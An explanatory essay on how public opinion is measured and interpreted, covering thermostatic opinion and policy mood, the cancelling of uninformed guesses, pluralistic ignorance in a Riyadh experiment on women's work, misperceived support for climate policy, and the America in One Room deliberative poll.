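The Monkey Cage's *The Public Is a Thermostat* (2010) suggested that American opinion had moved to the right because government had become more active and people wanted it to do less. Some commentators attributed the shift to the economy, and others to better Republican messaging.

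The way answers change with the budget is better evidence than stability that the aggregate measures something real. If everyone answered by tossing a coin, the percentages would be the same every year, whatever the budget. Still, only some of the public needs to pay attention to the budget to produce this pattern. If a fifth of people followed it, and support for more spending fell by 30 points among them, the national figure would drop by six points even if nobody else had noticed.

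Wlezien and his colleague Stuart Soroka think the response is much wider than that. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), they report that the public as a whole, including people who are not especially well informed, adjusts its preferences even in a polarised country. Newspapers and television give people a good enough idea of which way policy is heading.

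The thermostatic model also makes an unchanging percentage harder to interpret. If 60% of people wanted more health spending in 1975 and 60% wanted more in 1995, Page and Shapiro would have counted that as no change. But if spending had doubled in the meantime, people would have wanted a much higher total in 1995 than in 1975.

### Policy mood

James Stimson, another political scientist, wanted to know whether opinions on different policies move together. Pollsters rarely repeat the same question every year, so he devised a way to combine many incomplete series into an index of "policy mood", which measures how far the public leans towards liberal or conservative policies.

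The method only compares answers to the same question in different years. Suppose 40% of people give the liberal answer to a question about schools in 1980 and 44% do in 1984, a rise of a tenth. Another pollster asks about housing in 1984 and 1988, and the liberal share falls from 50% to 45%, a drop of a tenth. If the index starts at 100 in 1980, it goes to 110 in 1984 and 99 in 1988, although nobody asked either question in all three years. Stimson's version combines many such comparisons and gives more weight to questions that follow the common movement closely.

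In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Elizabeth Coggins, Stimson and Frank Baumgartner link the thermostat to issues that divide the parties, which make up most of the questions that interest political scientists. On these issues, opinion tends to move against whatever the government is doing. On issues where a society's values are changing, they say, opinion instead moves in one direction for a long time, whichever party is in power.

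The second pattern looks more like a change in what people believe. A conservative turn in mood under a liberal government may only mean that policy has moved further than many people wanted. The name "mood" can also mislead, because the index describes what many sets of answers have in common and can change without anyone feeling a national mood.

In *Public Opinion at the Macro Level* (2012), Robert Erikson argues that American politics looks more rational and predictable in the aggregate than individual voters' behaviour would suggest. The usual explanation is that individuals' errors cancel out.

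### When guesses cancel

Suppose 20% of people understand an issue and favour a policy by 70 to 30, while the other 80% answer at random. The share in favour will be

0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.54.

Even when four in five respondents are guessing, a poll still finds the majority view among those who understand the issue. But it greatly understates the size of that majority, because random answers pull every result towards 50%. Scott Althaus (2003), in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, calls this problem "the power of noise".

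The argument also needs the guesses to be even. If the uninformed lean only slightly the other way, with 45% in favour, the poll shows

0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.50,

and the majority has gone. If 40% of them are in favour, the result is 46%, and the poll names the wrong side. A five-point lean among people who know nothing about the subject is enough to hide a forty-point lead among people who do. Something as slight as a frightening word in the question could produce it.

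Page and Shapiro replied to the suggestion that people were merely tossing coins by pointing out that many poll results are lopsided. If 80% of people guessed evenly between two answers, each answer would get between 40% and 60%, whatever the rest thought. A poll that finds 75% in favour therefore rules out guessing on that scale, unless the guesses lean one way.

A bolder version of the argument is that majorities are wiser than their members. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if people judge a question independently, and each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, a large group's majority is almost certainly right. If each person has a 55% chance of being right, the majority of 101 people is right about 84% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 more than 99.9% of the time. But if each person has a 45% chance, the majority of 1,001 is almost certainly wrong. Many political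 questions also have no answer that is right for everyone, and people who listen to the same leaders don't judge independently.

### What a better-informed public would want

Larry Bartels describes a test of whether voters' errors cancel out in *How smart is the American voter?* He had applied it to the presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 in *Uninformed votes* (1996). He compared well-informed and less-informed voters who were otherwise similar, and used the differences to estimate how each person would have voted if fully informed.

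Individual voters' actual choices differed from their estimated fully informed choices by about 10 percentage points on average. These errors did not fully cancel out in the national results. Sitting presidents and their parties did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, enough to decide some elections, and Democrats did almost two points better. Bartels concluded that people's votes were about halfway between fully informed choices and coin tosses.

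Althaus applied the same reasoning to opinions on policy. He worried more about how unevenly political knowledge is spread than about how little people know on average. In a 1992 national survey, the best-informed quarter of respondents correctly answered an average of 15.6 of 18 factual questions about politics, and the worst-informed quarter averaged 2.5.

Unequal knowledge can distort a result even if every guess is perfectly random. Imagine a poll about raising a benefit, with 500 poorer and 500 richer respondents:

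| | Poorer | Richer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed people | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Share of them in favour | 80% | 30% | |
| Uninformed people, who split evenly | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| In favour in the poll | 280 | 190 | 470 |
| In favour if everyone were informed | 400 | 150 | 550 |

In the poll, 47% are in favour, but 55% would be if everyone thought like the informed members of their own group. Although the guesses cancelled out within each group, most people in the poorer group were guessing, so that group's informed view had little effect on the result.

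To estimate informed opinion from a real survey, Althaus statistically modelled how people's answers depend on their knowledge and on characteristics such as income, and how the effect of knowledge differs between groups. He then gave everyone the highest knowledge score, left their other characteristics unchanged, and recalculated the national result. He found that surveyed opinion sometimes came close to the estimate but often didn't. The differences did not all favour one side of politics. On economic issues, estimated informed opinion was more supportive of free markets and less supportive of government services than surveyed opinion.

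In a passage quoted in *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ*, Erikson found this informed public implausible because it wanted fewer services yet supported higher taxes. But one of Althaus's questions was about raising taxes to reduce the deficit, and someone worried about government debt could consistently want both.

A more serious problem is that people who know a lot about politics may differ from others in ways the model leaves out. They chose to follow the news, perhaps because they already cared about public debt. Teaching the same facts to someone who had never been interested might not lead him to the same view. And if everyone were well informed, politicians would make different arguments and promises, so people would be responding to a different kind of politics.

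These objections apply to the estimates of what an informed public would want. They do less to defend the idea that errors cancel out, because better-informed people give systematically different survey answers from less-informed people with similar backgrounds.

### Steady totals and changeable people

Experimenters regularly shift people's opinions by giving them a single argument, which is hard to reconcile with fifty years of steady poll percentages. *Is Public Opinion Stable?* (James Druckman and Thomas Leeper, 2011) gives several explanations. One is that random measurement errors cancel out. Another is that pollsters and experimenters study different issues. Polling companies mostly repeat questions on prominent subjects such as tax and defence, on which people tend to have firmer views, while experimenters look for subjects on which people can still be persuaded, such as the regulation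 of hog farms. Pollsters never ask about most of the policies that legislatures consider, so nobody knows how stable opinion on those would be.

The remaining explanation is that people outside the laboratory hear both sides. Druckman and Leeper illustrate this with an experiment from December 2009 on the Patriot Act, the American law that expanded surveillance after the attacks of September 2001. About 1,300 people rated their support for the law on a seven-point scale twice, about ten days apart. Before answering, some read that the law helped to prevent terrorism and others that it threatened civil liberties. The researchers also used psychological techniques to lead some people to form strong opinions at the first interview and others weak ones.

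People with weak opinions followed whichever argument they had read most recently, so those who read the opposite argument the second time changed direction. But the researchers had given each argument to about the same number of people. The average for everyone with weak opinions was therefore 4.40 at the first interview and 4.38 at the second, which a pollster who saw only those two numbers would have reported as stable opinion.

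People with strong opinions kept the view they formed after the first argument and resisted the second. They rated the terrorism argument at 5.05 out of 7 for effectiveness if they read it first, but at 4.29 if they had already read the civil liberties argument. Stable opinions are not always better considered, since these people's views depended on which argument they happened to read first.

National support for the Patriot Act changed little in the ten years after it became law. The two arguments appeared almost equally often in the *New York Times* between 2001 and 2005. If people across the country were moving back and forth as the weak-opinion group did, the steady percentage reflected a balance between the two campaigns and might have shifted quickly if one side had stopped arguing.

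### Majorities that nobody could share

Page and Shapiro also claimed that majority views on different issues typically fit a set of beliefs that one reasonably well-informed person could hold, which bears directly on whether the public has an attitude. They conceded that this was hard to show with numbers, but thought it evident to anyone who looked closely at the polls.

It is certainly not guaranteed, because majorities can contradict each other, as they did in the example about hospitals and taxes. The same can happen with a whole government budget. Suppose it balances exactly, and voters divide into three equal groups:

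| | Lower taxes | Unchanged spending | Balanced budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would borrow | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would cut services | Yes | No | Yes |
| Would keep taxes as they are | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each group has a workable plan that gives up one of the three aims. Two thirds of voters support each aim, but no government can achieve all three unless lower taxes somehow bring in as much money as before.

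Other methods besides majority voting have this problem. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), Christian List and Philip Pettit considered rules for turning individuals' judgements on connected propositions into collective ones. They required a rule to work for any consistent views people might hold, count everyone equally, and decide every proposition in the same way, using only what individuals think of that proposition. They proved that no such rule can always give a complete and consistent set of collective judgements. One rule that fails is to report the majority on each question separately, as pollsters do.

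The theorem shows that contradictions can happen, but not how often. Page and Shapiro noted that legislatures produce fairly steady policies, and suspected that such paradoxes mattered more in theory than in practice. They acknowledged that their data couldn't show whether majorities ranked packages of policies consistently, because pollsters usually asked only whether people favoured or opposed a single policy.

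Page and Shapiro saw a coherent set of majority views in the polls, but hardly anyone may hold all of those views. If 60% of people take the majority side on each of ten unrelated issues, the share who take it on all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about six people in a thousand.

The percentages are still real, in the way a country's rate of road deaths is real. That rate also changes little from year to year and falls when the government enforces speed limits, but nobody considers it an attitude the country holds. Whoever holds an attitude is under some pressure to deal with contradictions. A parliament with majorities for lower taxes, unchanged spending and a balanced budget has to give up one of the three before it can pass a budget, but when a poll finds the same majorities, none of the respondents has anything to reconsider.

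## Saudi men's views on women's work, and majorities that misjudge themselves

Respondents in the polls that Page and Shapiro collected learned nothing about one another's answers until the pollster published the results, so a majority could exist without its members knowing it. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) describes an experiment in Saudi Arabia that tested what people do when they learn how many others agree with them.

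In October 2017, 500 married men aged 18 to 35 took an anonymous survey on their phones at a hotel in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city. The average man knew 15 of the others in his group. Every other chair faced backwards so that nobody could see his neighbour's screen. Fewer than 15% of Saudi women had a job at the time, and by custom husbands usually made the final decision on whether their wives worked. Of the men surveyed, 87% agreed with the statement "In my opinion, women should be allowed to work outside of the home". Each man then guessed how many of the others in his group had agreed, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

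The researchers next showed a random half of the men how their own group had answered. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. Of the men who had not seen the group's answers, 23% signed their wives up, compared with 32% of those who had. The increase came from men who had not overestimated support, whose sign-up rate rose from 21% to 34%. Seeing the answers made no clear difference among men who had overestimated support. One would expect this pattern if fear of disapproval had held some husbands back, but the sample was too small to establish that the two groups responded differently.

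Three to five months later, surveyors telephoned the men again and got usable responses from 381 of them. In the informed group, 16% said their wives had applied for a job outside the home since the experiment, compared with 6% in the uninformed group. The share who said their wives had interviewed for such a job was 6% in the informed group (11 wives) and 1% in the uninformed group (2 wives). Slightly more wives in the informed group had a job outside the home, but the difference was not statistically significant.

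These results rely on what husbands said, and informed husbands may have felt freer to mention a wife's job search. A second experiment avoided this problem by using a company's records. A Saudi survey firm was recruiting about 300 women to conduct interviews for a day, either by telephone from home or in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It told a random group that 82% of young married men in a national survey thought women should be allowed to work outside the home. Of the women told this, 33% chose the malls and 26% turned up there to work, compared with 18% and 15% of the other women.

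The men might have exaggerated their support to please the researchers. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues used a list experiment in the national survey. Some men saw a list of policy positions and reported only how many they supported. Others did the same with a list that also included the statement about women, so no one had to reveal his own view of it. If the average counts were 2.0 and 2.8, 80% of men would support the statement. The actual estimate was also 80%, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly.

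A man can agree that women should be "allowed" to work and still prefer his own wife to stay at home, and about two thirds of the informed men took the gift card. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely replicated the underestimation but found markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family.

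### Pluralistic ignorance before Riyadh

Bursztyn and colleagues call their finding pluralistic ignorance, a term they trace to a 1931 work by Katz, Floyd Allport and Jenness. They define it as a situation in which most people privately hold an opinion but wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one. Allport insisted that public opinion existed only in individuals, and the term fits his theory because it refers to individuals' beliefs about one another.

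The groups at the hotel may not meet the strict definition. The median guess was 67%, so at least half the men thought that two thirds or more of their group agreed with them. These men knew they were in the majority but misjudged its size. The mistake could still affect what they did. A man who believes that 37% of his neighbours object to women working expects nearly three times as much disapproval as one who knows that only 13% do. The later telephone interviews come closer to the strict definition. Surveyors asked uninformed men how many of 30 randomly selected residents of the neighbourhood would agree. The average guess was only 44%, but nobody had polled those residents to check.

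In a study published in 1975, the sociologist Hubert O'Gorman found that most white Americans in 1968 substantially overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. A white opponent of segregation could therefore expect more hostility from other whites than most of them felt.

In 1993 the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published a series of surveys about drinking at Princeton University. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs three of them, reports that 132 students rated their own comfort with drinking on campus lower than they rated the average student's, on an 11-point scale. Prentice and Miller found the same gap among 242 other students when they varied the order of the questions. Students also thought their peers' attitudes varied less than they did, according to *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human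 Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026). A student with doubts could therefore feel unusual even though most other students had doubts too.

Prentice and Miller also interviewed some students again in December. According to the summary in *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (2022), men's private attitudes had moved towards the heavy-drinking norm, while women had mostly kept their own views. If people adjust their views to match what they wrongly think most others believe, most people may eventually come to believe it.

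### Why people misread one another

One explanation is that people know their own reasons but can see only what others do. A student who drinks despite feeling uneasy about it may take other students' drinking as evidence that they are comfortable with it. In Riyadh, husbands saw that very few women worked outside the home. In the national survey, only 4% of the men had a wife who did. A husband might reasonably conclude that other men objected, and if he kept his own wife at home, his neighbours could wrongly conclude the same about him.

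People may also hide their views deliberately. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification: the preferences people express depend on what is acceptable and may differ from what they want. His examples included the late Soviet Union, where many people opposed the government but believed others supported it. The philosophers who kept quiet about eating meat were in a similar position.

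If the majority keeps quiet, a minority that speaks up will seem larger than it is. The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described how this can reinforce itself in her theory of the spiral of silence. People who think they are in the minority say less, which makes their view seem even rarer and discourages others who share it from speaking. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, suggest that outspoken sceptics may have this effect on discussions of climate change.

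Both explanations suggest that people who talk about a subject should misjudge each other's views less. Bursztyn and colleagues found this in another national survey. Men who often discussed women's work with male friends and relatives judged other men's views fairly accurately on average, while those who rarely did were far off. This doesn't prove that talking made them more accurate, since men who already knew that others agreed may have found the subject easier to raise.

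People may also go on assuming that a view is common for years after most have dropped it, especially if laws and customs haven't changed. An earlier survey, the Arab Barometer of 2010–2011, found that 77% of Saudi men supported women working outside the home, as did 74% of those over 35. So a large majority had probably supported this for at least six years before the experiment.

### Support for climate policy

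The best-known recent cases concern climate change. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 Americans to guess what share of the country supported various policies. They compared the guesses with national surveys from the same year that used the same wording. In those surveys, 67% of Americans supported a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies with the money returned to the public, but the average guess was 37%. Support for building wind and solar power on public land was 80%, and the average guess was 43%.

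Between 79% and 88% of people guessed too low, depending on the question. Republicans gave lower estimates than Democrats, but even Democrats' average estimate of support for each policy was below half. Sparkman and colleagues call this a "false social reality" because supporters of these policies outnumbered opponents by about two to one, while people believed nearly the reverse.

*Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action*, published in 2024 by Andre, Boneva and colleagues, reports interviews with nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Of those interviewed, 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but people guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would say so. Our World in Data, a website that publishes social statistics, notes that the average guess was too low in every country. *Public support for climate action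 is underestimated in the German political domain*, by Sevincer, Hostlowsky and colleagues, reports a survey of 1,599 German politicians' offices, which underestimated support by even more than the public did.

### Guesses that drift towards the middle

Some of these gaps might come from the way people estimate percentages. Someone who is unsure how common something is will sensibly avoid extreme answers, and so guess too low for large majorities and too high for small minorities, whatever the subject. YouGov found that Americans on average estimated that 21% of adults are transgender, when the true figure is about 0.6%. Weisberg argues in *Muslims, Gays, and Vowels* that such errors are not enough to show prejudice or fear, which critics often blame for them, because ordinary estimation produces similar errors on many subjects.

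In 2026 Kevin Tiede and two colleagues published a test of this idea in *Nature Climate Change*, based on five experiments with more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. According to Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action*, one experiment asked people whether they would give 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, and then let them do it. Only 4% did, though 37% had said they would. Participants guessed that 34% would promise the money, which was slightly too low, and that 23% would give it, which was far too high. If people simply underestimated how much others cared about the climate, both guesses should have been too low.

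A simple formula shows how far such drift could go. Suppose people start from a typical share *c* and move some fraction *w* of the way towards the true share *t*:

guess = *c* + *w*(*t* − *c*).

If people start from 50% and adjust towards the truth, their guess about an 80% majority should never fall below 50%. Sparkman and colleagues found an average guess of 43%, so a pull towards 50% can't explain their results. But people might start lower. The American guesses were concentrated around 50% and 25%, and an equal mix of the two would average 37.5%, about what people guessed for the carbon tax. The last column below is calculated as if people start from 30% and move a quarter of the way towards the truth.

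| | Measured share | Average guess | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans who are transgender (YouGov) | 0.6% | 21% | 23% |
| Americans who are gay or lesbian (YouGov) | 3% | 30% | 23% |
| Gave 1% of income to WWF (Milligan) | 4% | 23% | 24% |
| Said they would give it (Milligan) | 37% | 34% | 32% |
| Americans for a carbon tax (Sparkman and colleagues) | 67% | 37% | 39% |
| Would give 1% of income, 125 countries (Andre and colleagues) | 69% | 43% | 40% |
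| Americans for wind and solar power on public land (Sparkman and colleagues) | 80% | 43% | 43% |
| Riyadh men for women's right to work outside the home (Bursztyn and colleagues) | 87% | 63% | 44% |

The formula comes close to most of the guesses, including all those about climate change. The fit is only suggestive, because the 30% and the quarter come from fitting these same figures, and the guesses come from different people answering different kinds of question. But it means an average guess on the wrong side of 50% isn't enough to show that people have a misconception specific to climate change. The Riyadh guesses are much more accurate than the formula predicts, probably because the men knew half the people in the room.

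Geiger and colleagues also found signs of drift. They asked people in 11 countries to estimate what share of their compatriots held each of five views of climate change. In China, 23% thought humans were mainly responsible for it and 64% thought they were partly responsible, but people overestimated the first group by 17 percentage points and underestimated the second by 29. They were probably spreading their guesses too evenly, since it is hard to see why else they would misjudge two groups of believers in opposite directions.

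Paying people for accurate guesses, as in Riyadh, discourages careless answers but doesn't remove the drift, since a cautious guess is often the most sensible one. Prentice and Miller's design deals with the problem better because their students rated themselves and the average student on the same scale, rather than estimating a percentage. Researchers can also check whether errors depend on people's surroundings. After allowing for people's own politics, Sparkman and colleagues found larger errors among Americans who lived in conservative states or followed conservative news. General uncertainty about percentages doesn't obviously explain that difference, so at least part of the gap probably comes from what people see and hear about others.

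The Riyadh experiment, which corrected the guesses of randomly chosen men, showed that learning the true figure changed what some of them did. It can't show why they had guessed too low, but even an error that comes from ordinary caution can have consequences if people act on it.

### Corrections that changed little

Corrections have had much less effect on climate action. Tiede and colleagues told some people that 68% of participants had been willing to give to WWF. These people became more willing to say they would give, but no more of them actually gave. Geiger and colleagues told people how many of their compatriots accepted that humans contribute to climate change. Believers became slightly more willing to voice their opinion, by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, but even that effect was uncertain. Their support for government action and willingness to change how they lived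 stayed the same.

The participants had probably paid attention to the message. In a follow-up in Brazil, where 88% held the majority view, believers who saw the message put the figure at 73% on average, compared with 64% for those who didn't see it. A German panel of 2,801 people gave a similar result. Those who had underestimated support for climate action corrected their estimates and two weeks later still remembered what they had learned, according to the University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little to boost people's support for action*. But their own beliefs, policy preferences and plans did not change. They initially thought climate policies were more feasible, but this effect had faded by the second interview.

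The result probably differed from Riyadh's because people had different reasons for holding back. A Saudi husband whose wife takes a job can expect his neighbours to notice, so it matters to him how many would object. A private donation to charity doesn't need their approval, and it costs the same however many others support the cause. A researcher Milligan quotes suggested that people might respond more to information about others' views when the behaviour is visible, as protesting is.

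Only 4% of people in the donation experiment gave 1% of their income when offered the chance, so the 69% worldwide who say they would may include many who wouldn't. Tiede warned against comparing the two figures too directly, since people might give more if they had longer to decide or could choose the charity. But someone who guesses that fewer than 69% are willing may be thinking of what people would do, not what they say they would do.

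### What publishing a majority does

Suppose that 60% of adults favour the drinks tax, but most of them believe that most people oppose it. On the summative account, the public favours the tax under majority rule, even if people are mistaken about one another's views. On Shokri's account, the public does not favour the tax, because most people don't believe that the majority favours it.

Beaud and Kaufmann argue that public opinion also refers to the "mutual knowledge" that ordinary people "hold, or think they hold, about each other". Since people may be wrong about what others think, public opinion in this sense can differ from what most people privately believe. American public opinion in 1968, for example, may have been more favourable to segregation than most white Americans were. Noelle-Neumann's definition also allows for this difference, because she understood public opinion as the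 views on controversial subjects that people can express in public without isolating themselves. If supporters of the drinks tax all expect disapproval and stay silent, opposition to the tax could be public opinion in her sense even though most people favour the tax.

These definitions capture the pressure people feel from one another, which a poll about the tax misses. But most people favour the tax and share a false belief about how many others do, so it would be misleading to say simply that the public opposes it.

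Allport hoped that accurate polls would cure pluralistic ignorance. In the drinks tax example, publishing the result could give supporters the awareness they lacked. But a supporter who reads the figure privately learns only that most people agree with her, and may think that nobody else knows. If the figure leads the evening news, she can also expect her neighbours to have heard it and to know that she has. She can then speak up for the tax as a common view and expect others to recognise it as one.

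The men in Riyadh saw the figures on their own phones, and the information didn't spread far. Months later, informed men guessed that 57% of their neighbours supported women working outside the home, while uninformed men from the same neighbourhoods still guessed 44%. The informed men had only partly applied what they saw at the hotel to their whole neighbourhood.

So a published poll can help to create a collective attitude, in the limited sense of a view that most people hold and know to be the majority view. This partly supports the charge that surveys create the opinion they report. But in these cases people held their individual opinions before anyone published the total, and the German panel suggests that people can learn of a majority without changing their own minds. Publication also doesn't give anyone a group-related reason for favouring the tax, which Shokri requires, or commit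 anyone to the view, which Gilbert requires.

People who trust a wrong figure can also believe they know what everyone thinks. In 1936 a reader who trusted the *Literary Digest* poll could believe that most of the country preferred Landon and assume that millions of other readers believed it too.

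## America in One Room and opinion after deliberation

The men in Riyadh learned how many others agreed with them, but not why. In a Deliberative Poll, people spend several days discussing reasons for and against a policy and then answer the pollster's questions again. According to Salon's *Civil discourse over "civil war"* (2019), James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, had devised the method more than thirty years earlier, and organisers had since used it over a hundred times around the world.

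Pollsters first conduct an ordinary poll of a random sample. Participants then receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members hold differing views has checked these materials for accuracy and balance. The organisers bring the sample together, usually for a long weekend, and randomly assign people to small groups. A moderator, trained not to reveal her own views, guides each group through the competing arguments. The groups also agree on questions to put to panels of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, participants privately fill in the same questionnaire as before. A control group answers the questionnaire both times without the briefing or discussions, so the organisers can separate the effect of the event from the effect of the news.

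Fishkin wanted to learn what each person in a Deliberative Poll had come to think, without pressure to go along with the others, so participants don't vote or try to reach agreement. Members of a citizens' jury or citizens' assembly, by contrast, usually work towards a shared recommendation.

### A weekend in Dallas

For America in One Room, NORC, formerly the National Opinion Research Center, recruited 526 registered voters from its national panel. They met in Dallas from 19 to 22 September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that all but three stayed to the end and that another 844 voters formed the control group. In groups of about 13, the participants discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly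 favour) before and after the discussions.

The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On these, at least 15% of each party had chosen the most extreme rating, at opposite ends of the scale, and most party members who took a side agreed with their own party's extreme. Opinion on some of them moved a long way:

| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to come back legally | 79% → 40% for | 63% → 78% against |
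| Admit fewer refugees | 65% → 34% for | 58% → 75% against |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 36% → 61% for | 89% → 95% for |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 23% → 62% for | 66% → 88% for |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 69% → 48% for | 76% → 80% against |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 63% → 71% against | 82% → 59% for |
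| Give every newborn a government bond to use from age 18 | 15% → 5% for | 62% → 21% for |

Republicans changed their views most on immigration and Democrats on ambitious economic programmes, while the control group hardly changed. Democrats worried about how much some of the programmes would add to the national debt, and people from different regions doubted that one minimum wage would suit the whole country.

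The party figures come from roughly 120 Republicans and 180 Democrats. With 120 people, a result of 40% has a sampling margin of about nine points either way. The true figure after deliberation might therefore be 35% or 45%, but chance can't explain a fall from 79% to 40%.

Republicans and Democrats ended up closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. They moved slightly further apart on some others, including the Green New Deal, a plan for large investments in infrastructure and renewable energy. The organisers later wrote in Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy* that all 26 showed significant depolarisation, but their article on the results reports this only for people who had started at 0 or 10. Someone who starts at 10 can only stay or move down, and Converse's work suggests that many such people would move without any deliberation. The organisers therefore compared them with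 the control group, and the changes remained significant on all 26.

### What the weekend adds to a poll

Bourdieu complained that polls make people answer questions they have not asked themselves. Fishkin says people haven't thought about a policy because one opinion among millions makes no difference, so the effort isn't worth it. In a group of 13, people can expect the others to listen and ask for their reasons. By Sunday afternoon the participants had considered the questions, but they had little say in choosing them. An earlier NORC survey about what the public wanted candidates to discuss largely determined the five broad subjects, while the proposals came from presidential candidates and other policymakers. This supports Bourdieu's observation that pollsters follow the politicians' agenda.

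The design also addresses the complaint that respondents form their opinions alone. People in Dallas heard objections from strangers and had to reply to them, which is closer than a doorstep interview to Dewey's hope for a public formed by communication. They still filled in the questionnaire privately, so they could give an unpopular view without openly disagreeing with twelve others.

America in One Room does much less to answer Blumer's objection. He thought public opinion formed among groups with unequal power, whereas the organisers deliberately gave every participant equal standing. A senator who reads that Democratic support for the newborns' bond fell sharply learns nothing about which organisations would campaign for the bond.

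To address a lack of information, participants had the briefings, the experts and neutral fact-checkers who answered questions during the event. But information alone may do little to change people's minds. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier Deliberative Polls in which researchers tested the parts of the process separately, and people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. If so, statistical estimates of informed opinion may not predict what people would think after a weekend like this one, because they simulate greater knowledge but not discussion.

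### The organisers' choices

Somebody has to decide which arguments belong in a balanced briefing. The advisory committee and subject experts with opposing views checked the Dallas materials, and more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. These are good safeguards against open bias, but they can't determine which comparisons are relevant. Democrats who learned what a bond for every newborn would cost might have reacted differently if they had also seen the cost of existing tax reliefs for the rich, and there is no neutral rule for deciding whether a briefing should include that.

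Only registered voters took part, so no undocumented immigrants were present. But many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances, whose circumstances came up in the group discussions. Hearing about them may have influenced Republicans as much as any argument in the briefing.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion often makes people more extreme, because they hear mostly arguments for their own side and want to match their friends' views. Fishkin and his colleagues accept that ordinary political talk may work this way, and they designed the event to prevent it. The same voters might therefore have moved apart in a different kind of discussion. NORC's *America in One Room* describes the experiment as a test of whether it "could moderate peoples' opinions". Stanford CDDRL's *America in One Room*, a university research centre's page about a later event on democratic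 reform, gives the purpose as finding out what Americans "would really think". These aims are hard to reconcile, because if the format tends to bring partisans together, their agreement at the end is partly evidence about the format.

A defender can answer that opinion always forms under some conditions, and that an election campaign, with its advertising and one-sided news, is hardly neutral. This is true, so an ordinary poll doesn't reveal opinion in a pure state either, but campaign conditions are the ones most people live in.

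### Ten months later

NORC questioned both groups again in July 2020. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, averaged each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0, the most liberal, to 10, the most conservative. The participants' average scores were:

| Subject | Before the event | Just after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
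| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |

More than two thirds of the shift on immigration had disappeared, as had about five sixths of the shifts on the economy and foreign policy. Only the small change on health care persisted. The researchers write that, compared with the control group, the long-term effects on policy views "appear to wash out". Partisans' feelings towards the other party had warmed by 13 or 14 points on a 100-point scale, but this warming had also faded considerably.

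We would expect this from Zaller and Feldman's theory, since people more easily recall reasons they have thought about recently. On the last day in Dallas, participants had just spent a weekend considering arguments from both sides, but by July they had been hearing from the campaigns for months.

Participants' voting intentions, however, differed sharply from the control group's. In October 2020, 59.5% intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a lead of 28 points, compared with under 4 points in the control group. The researchers attribute this to a "civic awakening", since participants followed the campaign more closely, knew more about who controlled Congress and were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing.

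The raw gap almost certainly exaggerates the effect, because the two groups differed from the start. The control group contained about 5 percentage points more Republicans and 11 points more people with no education beyond high school, and its average policy score was a third of a point more conservative. The researchers show that these differences stayed much the same as people dropped out of the study, so dropout doesn't explain the gap, but the original differences remain. They also used the control group to predict how each participant would vote, based on background and earlier views. Participants with middling policy views chose Biden more often than predicted, so there may well have been a real effect, but the researchers estimate that changed policy views account for only about two percentage points of it.

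The organisers say in Persuasion that later events on climate and democratic reform produced similar depolarisation, and that the climate event also affected how participants voted a year later. Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues*, which also comes from the people who ran the events, reports that the share of participants dissatisfied with American democracy fell from 72% to 54% at the event on democratic reform.

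### Opinions the public would have

The Christian Science Monitor's *What happens when America is condensed into one room* reports that support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return fell from 45% to 25%, apparently across all participants. A senator voting on the proposal that autumn could say that about 45% of voters favoured it, and that perhaps 25% would if they all spent a weekend as the participants had, but not that 25% already did.

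Fishkin claims that a Deliberative Poll represents what the public would think under good conditions for thinking. This is a reasonable inference about what would happen. If a sample resembles the electorate beforehand, the electorate would probably change in much the same way given the same experience. In Salon, Fishkin went further and called the event a pilot for "a more substantive form of public opinion". That suggests the 25% already belongs to the public in some sense.

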